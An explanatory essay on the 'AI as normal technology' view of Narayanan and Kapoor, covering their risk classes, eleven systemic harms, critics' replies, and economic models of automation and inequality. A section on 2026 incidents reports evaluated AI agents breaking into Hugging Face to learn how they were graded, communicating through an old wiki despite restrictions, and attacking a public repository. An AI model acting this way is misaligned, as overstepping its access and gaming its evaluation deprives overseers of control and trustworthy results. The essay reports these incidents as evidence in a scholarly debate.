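# The systemic risks that the "AI as normal technology" view puts first, and the case for each

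## The normal-technology view and the risks it lists

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects arrive gradually and stay under human control. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in an essay of that name, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They argue against the view that AI systems will soon far exceed human abilities ("superintelligence") and that people may lose control of them. They worry less about sudden catastrophe, the first concern of people who hold that view, than about how companies, governments and individuals will use AI for their own ends.

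Narayanan and Kapoor were already known as critics of exaggerated claims about AI through their book and newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. The essay reached a much larger audience, partly by luck, because it came out two weeks after *AI 2027*. That scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI systems that speed up their own development and escape human control within a few years. Commentators have treated the two texts as opposites ever since. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), pointing out that they compare AI to electricity, which would count as scepticism only in Silicon Valley.

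"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. The paper presents its prediction as the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

### From invention to diffusion

The prediction rests on the claim that a new AI method changes little until someone builds a product on it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor call that last, slow stage diffusion. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage an example, a measure and a set of speed limits.

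| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of whether professionals work better with the product | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
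| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Electricity is the main precedent for the normal-technology view. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains from electric power barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners got little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, which required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers.

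Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on safety-critical work includes a tool for predicting sepsis that Epic, a health-records company, sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already suspected an infection. Errors like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. Outside safety-critical work, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

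Those figures are now more than two years old, and adoption has not been slow everywhere. Narayanan grants that software engineers took up coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) particularly fast. But he argues in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that writing code was only about a third of the job, and that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what goes out to customers still take at least as much human time as before. He also reported that in his team's tests of models released over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

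Because the delays in the causal chain lie outside the laboratory, neither a leap in what models can do nor a disappointing model is evidence for or against the view. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in the guide, after readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 had warmed to their essay. Rapid change in consequential work would count against the view. They name the adoption rate of new applications as the thing to watch, which is a fair but slow test.

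The claim about control needs a separate argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they argue that capability doesn't have to turn into power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, because people decide what access a system gets. They list familiar engineering methods for limiting that power: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system past a set threshold, and permissions that cover only what a task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to be directing AI systems and checking their results. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They note in the guide that a reader can accept the economic argument and reject the one about safety, or the reverse.

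### Five classes of risk, eleven systemic harms

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the risks of AI into five classes:

- **Accidents:** failures that neither the developer nor the user intended.
- **Arms races:** competing companies or countries deploying ever more powerful AI with too little oversight.
- **Misuse:** people using AI with ill intent, for example to write phishing emails or to help make a biological weapon.
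- **Misalignment:** an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user.
- **Systemic risks:** harms that fall short of catastrophe but are large in scale and go beyond the immediate effects of any single AI system.

"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI from its analysis because military AI involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The exclusion matters for the fifth class of risk as well as for arms races, since a government that uses AI to tighten its control at home may rely on its army to do so.

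The systemic class gets four paragraphs. In the first of them Narayanan and Kapoor name eleven harms, in a single sentence and without grouping them. Ten of the eleven fit under three headings:

- **Inequality:** massive job losses in specific occupations, worsening labour conditions, and rising inequality itself.
- **Social trust:** the erosion of that trust, the pollution of the information ecosystem, and the decline of the free press.
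- **Power:** concentration of power, democratic backsliding (the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks on those in office), mass surveillance, and the enabling of authoritarianism.

The remaining harm is the entrenchment of bias and discrimination. Of the eleven harms, it is the most closely related to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes. A bias in a shared model can then shut the same people out everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw this connection or list monoculture among the harms. They mention monoculture only in the policy part of the essay, in a remark about the security weaknesses of software that many users share.

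The headings are for convenience, and some harms could go under more than one. For instance, a handful of companies holding most of the AI market is both a concentration of power and a cause of inequality.

### What the essay ranks and what it leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, the systemic risks become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones, because systemic risks come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, with AI amplifying instabilities that already exist. Someone who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They say little about how severe the systemic harms would be, only that these harms are unlikely to threaten human existence but still extremely serious.

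Narayanan and Kapoor do not rank the eleven systemic harms by severity, likelihood or timing. They also do not estimate the size of any harm or offer separate evidence for each. They support the list as a whole with a historical precedent. The Industrial Revolution brought rapid urban growth, harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and political upheavals followed.

A few remarks elsewhere suggest that economic harm and concentrated power concern them most. When they describe people using AI for their own ends, their examples include terrorism, cyberwarfare and the undermining of democracy, but they single out "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities" as the most common case. One of Narayanan's World Bank slides is headed "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". In discussing accidents, they say that a company so large that its failure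 could bring down much else is a bigger problem than the accident itself. These remarks don't establish a ranking, though, because the most common harm isn't necessarily the gravest, and the comparison with accidents is again between classes of risk.

The same remarks blur the boundary between misuse and systemic risk. Terrorism and cyberwarfare count as misuse in the fivefold scheme, but here they appear in the same sentence as inequality, as further cases of people using AI for their own purposes. Systemic harms seem to differ from misuse in that they don't require a criminal or an enemy, because ordinary firms and agencies can produce them by doing what already benefits them.

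### What Narayanan and Kapoor added later

In their guide of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected readers who had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They wrote that powerful technologies, from the car to social media, have had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. AI was already having unexpected effects. Few observers had foreseen how common AI companions would become, or the episodes of "AI psychosis" linked to chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. Many had called AI manipulation of elections imminent, but it had not happened by then. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that what AI's social impacts would look like in three to five years was "anyone's guess".

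If social effects are this hard to foresee, the list of eleven is best read as a set of plausible candidates drawn from history, and it may omit the worst harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point more abstractly when they say that the core of their thesis is the causal account of how AI affects society and doesn't include any specific impact.

The other correction concerned resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. In the original essay they had presented it mainly as an answer to possible catastrophes. They now said they should have been clearer that it also matters for more diffuse harms. The addition is sensible but thin, because they do not explain what resilience to a slow decline of the press, for example, would involve beyond the essay's general advice to protect the free press and fair labour markets.

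In his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan argued that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future impacts look very different from past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, better successors. A footnote in the guide had included the caveat that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, and by the summer of 2026 this caveat was part of the opening argument.

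He conceded little else. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence as separate developments, none of which necessarily leads to the others. Curing a disease, for example, still requires clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, however capable the AI system that proposed the drug. He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people work through problems of reliability, integration and regulation.

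In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor named copywriters and translators as occupations with substantial job losses. In his Seoul keynote, however, Narayanan said that the number of human translators had stayed more or less stable and that forecasters expected it to remain so. His own account therefore makes doubtful one of the few concrete examples behind the listed harm of "massive job losses in specific occupations."

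The other passage was about companies that AI systems own and run, including hiring and firing people. Many safety researchers ask whether such systems would be aligned. Narayanan answered that this world would be dystopian whether or not the systems were aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. The harm he describes is systemic in scale, but it doesn't quite fit the essay's explanation of where such harms come from, because here people do damage by handing decisions over to AI rather than by using it to get what they want.

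### Kindred views

Several scholars share parts of this outlook independently of Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2023, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Power and Progress*, a thousand-year history of who gained from new technology. In a Markus' Academy lecture on the book, also titled *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu criticized what he calls the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that technical progress automatically raises pay by leading firms to hire more workers. One counterexample is that English peasants had no net gain in wealth between 1100 and 1300, while better farming helped pay for cathedrals. In *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (MIT News, 2023), Johnson said automation had been tolerable in the past because people had new tasks to do and society had enough countervailing power to make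 owners share the gains.

Acemoglu and Johnson's concerns, which include wages, surveillance and misinformation, overlap heavily with the eleven harms. They also argue that those who profit from AI gain political influence, which they can use to protect their profits, a point that Narayanan and Kapoor do not develop.

The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about markets. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, they cite Narayanan and Kapoor to support the claim that AI is often more valuable as a collaborator than as a replacement because it is not reliable enough to act alone. But they do not expect companies to act on this. They argue that firms see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it, and that much of the AI field sees building machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest aim. Narayanan and Kapoor,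 by contrast, expect people to stay in charge mainly because of market forces. If the economists are right, inequality could grow even where every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi start from social institutions. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they and two colleagues argued that large models are a means for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as social technology*, published in May 2026 by the same institute as the normal-technology essay, compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. All three compress a complicated world into simpler summaries, such as prices or census categories. Every summary leaves something out,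 and what it leaves out helps some people and hurts others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, a crude grading scheme for grain let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with bad, so that the blend only just earned the higher grade. They did this at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain, who felt cheated but struggled to explain how.

This gives Farrell and Shalizi a mechanism for systemic harm, which the normal-technology essay mostly lacks. Farrell made this criticism in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), where he argues that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sweeping social consequences but, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what these might be. He also drops the word "normal", because he thinks the changes since the Industrial Revolution have been strange all along. But his and Shalizi's claims about where AI leads are more hesitant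 than those in the list of eleven. They write that no one really knows whether it will make societies more vulnerable to authoritarian rule, and they tentatively bet that AI-assisted bureaucracies will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics suppose.

The number of people who count as proponents of the normal-technology view therefore depends on the test. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is generous and includes anyone who shares their causal account, whatever they call it. Farrell would probably meet it on the speed of change. In an interview with Sahay (2026), *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, he again doubted that AI would transform society quickly. But he rejects the label, and Acemoglu and Johnson's case is about the direction of technology and the balance of power, and depends little on how fast AI spreads. The word "proponents" is more accurate if it refers only to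 Narayanan and Kapoor, with the others treated as allies whose evidence supports particular harms on the list.

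## Why systemic risks are placed above catastrophic ones

The term "systemic risk" has at least three meanings in discussions of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use it for large-scale harms that go beyond any single AI system and can occur even when no system fails. For example, if thousands of employers use AI to hold down wages, every system may be doing what its owner wants, but their combined effect is harmful.

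In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one institution's failure will spread to others through the debts and contracts that connect them, as happened after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Algorithmic monoculture is fairly close to this sense, because a flaw in a shared model affects everyone who relies on it. Inequality doesn't fit this sense, because it can grow without any institution or system failing.

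The European Union's AI Act ties systemic risk to the most capable general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include threats to democratic processes, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Companies assessing systemic risk under the Act must therefore study dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor would class as misuse or misalignment. A small model that thousands of landlords used to screen tenants would fall outside the Act's definition, although it could do systemic harm in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

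### The argument, premise by premise

Narayanan and Kapoor do not set out their ranking as a formal argument, but a reader can assemble one from different parts of the essay:

1. AI systems will stay under human control.
2. Defences outside the model can block catastrophic harms, whether a malicious user or a misaligned system is behind them.
3. Systemic harms come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, so keeping AI under control does not prevent them.
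4. AI amplifies instabilities that society already has.
5. Systemic harms therefore matter more than catastrophic ones.

The premise about control depends partly on how far AI can outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks resemble chess, where computers are vastly better than humans. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In forecasting, they think most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves. If AI has no overwhelming advantage in such tasks, ordinary engineering controls are more likely to contain it.

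Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for defences outside the model with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, because the criminal purpose lies in how the attacker combines the email with other steps. A model therefore cannot refuse to help thieves without also turning away honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. They favour controls on buying materials and screening of orders to protect against biological weapons, and they expect much the same defences to protect against misaligned AI.

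"AI as Normal Technology" also calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and that further research could settle the question. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements removed the doubt. The paper doesn't count nuclear war as speculative, because the uncertainty there comes from how events will unfold, and more observation probably won't resolve it.

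The premise about self-interest is the easiest to accept, because a firm can use AI to exploit its workers without losing control of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their concern as "simply about the current path of capitalism".

The claim that AI amplifies existing social instabilities instead of creating new ones has some practical merit. People can observe those instabilities now, and policies that support a free press or fair labour markets will be useful whatever happens to AI. But the claim does not separate systemic harms from catastrophic ones, because AI could also amplify the existing threat of bioterrorism. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and conclude that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since the same defences work with or without AI. By that reasoning, inequality wouldn't be an AI risk either, because taxes and wage bargaining can reduce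 it whatever its cause.

The claim also does not settle how large the harm could be, since amplification can make a tolerable problem intolerable. It may not cover every case either. The harmful effects of flattering chatbots, which surprised most observers, are hard to describe as a larger version of an old instability.

Putting systemic risks first also requires a judgement about severity, because Narayanan and Kapoor think systemic harms are unlikely to threaten human existence. Someone who gives extinction even a small probability could accept everything they write about systemic harms and still put catastrophe first, by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that calculation. They argue that forecasters have no useful record of similar events and no precise model to work from, so estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgements that often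 differ by orders of magnitude. They want policymakers to choose measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

This is a sensible rule for choosing policies, but it can't be used to rank risks. If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, then Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systemic risks are "far more important" is a personal judgement too.

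Other writers ranked the risks similarly in autumn 2026, when warnings of extinction were unusually prominent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, responded that he worried more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people, which covers misuse as well as systemic harm. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, called AI development's problems widespread and multiplying, but saw no "digital demon" among them.

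### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to correct many of AI's failures, so they need a reason to think systemic harms will persist. The most useful one in the essay comes from a comparison between self-driving cars and social media. They use the comparison to explain when competition leads companies to neglect safety. They don't apply it to systemic harms, but it extends to them fairly naturally.

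Narayanan and Kapoor found that safer self-driving car companies tended to be more successful commercially. Waymo was the most cautious and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to tell how these would affect the company. When a car crashes, people can usually establish whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Regulators could also threaten to revoke a company's licence.

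Social media companies have faced much weaker pressure. Critics blame many social ills on the algorithms that choose what users see, but researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms do. Meanwhile, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations in their own feeds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society has had more than a century to develop expectations about transport safety. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

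AI can increase inequality even when the people it harms know whom to blame. When a company replaces its staff with AI, the staff know who did it, but they are not the company's customers, and investors may welcome the savings. The dismissed workers have little power over the company, unlike a nervous passenger, who can choose a different taxi. The effect on wages across a whole economy is harder to trace because it results from many firms' decisions at once.

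The erosion of social trust is the risk most like the social media case, and much of it would happen on the same platforms. An investigator may trace a fake video to its maker, but nobody can work out how much one company contributed to a general decline in trust in real footage.

Monoculture can harm people without their knowing it. A job applicant rejected by ten employers sees ten separate decisions and may never learn that the same model scored every application. Each employer may also have had good reason to choose that model. Security failures are easier to attribute. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the dangers of shared software with the worms (self-spreading malicious programs) that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In that case, the product at fault was clear.

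When power is entrenched, the responsible party is usually obvious but difficult to punish. Customers of a dominant company may have no alternative. Governments are not subject to market pressure, and one that uses AI to watch its opponents may also control the regulators and courts that are supposed to restrain it.

So the four harms don't closely resemble the self-driving car case, apart from some security failures under monoculture. This difference supports the ranking better than the amplifier claim does, because it explains why systemic harms would continue unless governments acted. But it does less to show that markets will prevent catastrophes, since the car companies learned from accidents that were small enough to allow it.

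### Thompson's split verdict

The ranking needs separate arguments that AI's economic effects will be slow and that its dangers are manageable. If AI diffuses slowly, sudden mass unemployment becomes unlikely, and the main economic question is who gains and who loses over several decades. But slow diffusion does not protect against an engineered disease. It may even make some systemic harms less urgent, since those that depend on widespread adoption will take time to arrive.

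The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the first argument but not the second. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he called the normal-technology essay one of the wisest pieces about AI he had read and found that much of the economic evidence fitted it. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and US unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were both rising for radiologists, who had recently seemed vulnerable to automation.

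Thompson was much more worried about safety. He pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers do not know what abilities will emerge. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling products the government considers too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published later in May 2026. They agreed that their two arguments were separate. The labour-market argument depends on the speed of diffusion, while the misuse argument depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They conceded that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

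Kapoor and Narayanan objected to the remedy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of reach. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but they were partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the most capable models were at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, partly because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The remedy would therefore require increasingly strict controls on what people can publish and build.

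"AI as Normal Technology" favors investing in resilience and cites the history of computer security in support. Automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. These tools were freely available, but defenders benefited from them more than attackers did because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. The US government's attempts to restrict encryption were less successful. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

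Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk during the next transition, and that attackers had completely overwhelmed defenders for a time in the early days of the internet. They argued that governments had neglected resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they considered the US federal government bad at all of these.

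The reply makes a good case against broad restrictions, but it weakens the case for ranking systemic risks above catastrophic ones. If misuse is manageable only when governments invest in resilience, and they mostly have not, misuse may deserve as much attention as the systemic harms for now. Thompson could accept all of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence about encryption and still draw that conclusion.

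### The objection that AI is too capable to be normal

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed the premises more directly. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written on behalf of the *AI 2027* team, he predicted that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years and then overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

He also argued that the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI has an impact, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis predictors, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The main actors in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If these adopt AI quickly, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. This objection is strong because "AI as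 Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis.

Alexander accepted that monitoring and restricted access would help control AI while it was roughly as capable as people. He thought they would be about as useful against a far more capable system as ordinary computer security is against a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security but still need to know whether their own staff are loyal, and he saw alignment as the equivalent for AI.

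The category of speculative risk seemed incoherent to Alexander. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as non-speculative, yet forecasters disagree widely about its likelihood. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Alexander argued that for both nuclear war and the risks called speculative, people have to act on uncertain judgements, and facts that nobody yet knows could prove decisive. He compared dismissing speculative risks to the view of some commentators in early March 2020 that a COVID-19 pandemic required too many unproven assumptions to be worth much worry.

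In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they felt Alexander was mostly talking past them. On self-improvement, they replied that an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. On doctors, they cited a different survey, in which most doctors used AI but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Other uses included transcribing dictated notes. The two surveys measured different things, so neither refutes the other. Alexander's objection about speculative risk remains a serious one, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not respond to it in the guide. He is right that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred, but that doesn't mean every imaginable catastrophe deserves equal attention.

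Later critics have mostly developed the same themes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 Substack essay, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on alignment. Its author acknowledged on LessWrong that it overlapped heavily with Alexander's reply. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a world in which AI had automated large parts of most occupations, as Narayanan expects, would be highly abnormal. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, because they use "normal" to describe how technology affects society and expect the results to be surprising.

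### AI agents that broke into real systems

In 2026, new evidence emerged in the dispute about misalignment. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and some attacked a public software repository. Anthropic also had incidents.

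In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) took a position between two camps. Many AI safety researchers saw an alignment crisis that would worsen as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while many security professionals saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the security professionals that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but did not think those methods would be enough for more capable agents.

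They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. But they argued that the incidents otherwise supported their view. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public learned of their behaviour and reacted fiercely while the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

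These incidents weaken one of the main reasons for thinking catastrophic misalignment unlikely. They do not show that it will happen, so the risk may still count as speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's special sense. In their 2025 essay, they argued that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke the law to do so, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But in 2026 the agents caused harm during the testing that was supposed to catch such behaviour.

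Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence about control has changed too. In September 2025, the guide described controlling AI without alignment as not particularly hard and requiring no scientific breakthroughs. A year later, they called for research into better methods and were "cautiously optimistic" that control could keep pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improving AI. They still treat alignment as one defence among many and want resilience to become central. The premise that AI stays under human control now looks more like a goal that requires investment than a safe prediction.

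### The objection to "normal" itself

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, doesn't think AI is about to destroy humanity, but she objects to calling it normal. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, argued that stories of doom exaggerate what AI can do and leave people powerless to respond. She thought that calling AI normal also makes it seem inevitable, by implying that technology always moves towards what is called progress. She drew on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in post-war America and found that engineers served the interests of owners and government agencies while presenting their work as neutral.

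It is partly unfair to accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of treating AI as inevitable. They explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and much of their essay is about how institutions can shape it. But they assume that capable AI will spread, and they mostly advise on how to adapt to it. Two weeks before Watters spoke, Kapoor and colleagues criticised people who treat existing institutions as fixed and work to limit AI adoption. They accepted that slowing change can buy time but thought that preserving the status quo for its own sake hinders progress, though Watters would probably ask who decides what counts as progress.

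Her emphasis on power also shows that the premise about human control is ambiguous about which humans are in control. A company's owners or the officials of a police state could keep AI firmly under their control while everyone else had no say in how it was used.

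## Inequality: who gains when AI takes over tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor list increasing inequality as a systemic harm but do not specify which kind. AI could change the gap between workers, such as a novice and a veteran in the same office, or translators and nurses. It could change how a country's income is divided between labour (people's pay) and capital (the owners of companies, property and machines). It could also change the gap between rich and poor countries.

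These gaps can move in opposite directions. An AI assistant that brings a call centre's weakest staff up to the standard of its best narrows the gap between them. But it may also let the owner run the call centre with half the staff, which would widen the gap between owner and workers. If the call centre is in Manila and the owner is in California, the gap between countries may widen too. We can therefore infer little about one gap from evidence about another, although people on both sides of the debate often make that inference.

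### The task model

Many economists who study automation use a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, divides production into tasks that people do and tasks that machines do. An accountant's job, for example, combines entering figures, spotting errors and talking to clients. Automation moves a task from people to machines. In older models, by contrast, better technology makes every worker more productive, and wages rise roughly in step with output.

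Automation pushes wages both down and up. Displacement lowers them, because employers no longer pay anyone to do the task. Productivity gains raise them, because cheaper production makes the economy richer and people spend some of the extra income on things that still need human work. New tasks that people do better than machines also raise wages, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call "reinstatement". Computers, for instance, displaced clerks who did sums by hand but created work for programmers.

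Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In the simplest version of the model, where each task always receives the same fraction of spending, the labour share is the fraction of tasks that people do. Automation therefore lowers the labour share and new tasks raise it. Whether automation also lowers total wages depends on how much output grows.

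In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI takes over tasks that used to pay workers 12, and output rises to 104.

| Case | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| AI, no new tasks | 104 | 48 | 56 | 46.2% |
| AI, new tasks pay 10 | 104 | 58 | 46 | 55.8% |
| AI, new tasks pay 15 | 104 | 63 | 41 | 60.6% |

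If new tasks pay workers 10, the economy is 4% richer but its workers are poorer. Workers need new tasks worth 12 to get back to their old total income. To regain their old share they need 14.4, because 60% of the economy's new income of 104 is 62.4. Between 12 and 14.4, workers earn more than before but receive a smaller share of income, so politicians could correctly call the result either a gain or a loss for labour.

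For simplicity, the table holds pay for the remaining human tasks at 48. If those tasks kept their 48% share of spending as the economy grew, they would pay about 49.9. Workers would then gain about 2 from higher productivity, against a loss of 12 from displacement. Output would have to reach 125 for productivity alone to bring wages back to 60. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about technology that is only slightly better than the people it replaces. It displaces as many workers as a much better technology would but adds little to output.

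The totals also don't show who gets the new work. The bookkeeper who loses a job is probably not the engineer who supervises the new system. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a summary of research from an economics institute, treats movement between occupations as crucial. If displaced workers can easily change occupation, the shock spreads across the labour market and wage gaps between occupations narrow. If they can't, the workers most exposed to AI bear most of the loss, and wages in some occupations can fall even when the economy as a whole gains.

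Narayanan and Kapoor expect what the task model calls reinstatement, though they don't use the model themselves. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that automating something makes it cheap, and that people then concentrate on work machines don't yet do, including tasks that may not exist today. They expect supervising AI to be a large part of this work. They also use an example from Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers. Drivers inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers, and Levy thinks these tasks will be much harder to automate than highway driving.

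In *What Everyone’s Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, an episode of the Capitalisn't podcast, Narayanan recalled a newspaper article from more than 15 years earlier that predicted software would reduce the number of lawyers. The number went up a lot instead, and he explained that people file more lawsuits when legal work becomes cheaper. He expects full automation to be the exception in most professions.

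Both arguments have limits. Cheaper legal work may lead to more lawsuits, but cheaper tax software doesn't increase the number of returns people file. New tasks may also pay less than the old ones, especially if supervising an AI system takes less skill than doing the work by hand. And new tasks don't always appear soon enough to replace the ones lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 paper found that in US industries over the previous three decades, displacement had accelerated, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly.

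### What happened to wages in the Industrial Revolution

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Industrial Revolution as the precedent for their list of harms. In the best-known account of its effect on wages, *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared British output with real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers at the end of this period. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

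The labour share followed the same path in Allen's figures, falling from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovering by around 1900. Meanwhile, capital's share more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%, and stayed near that level.

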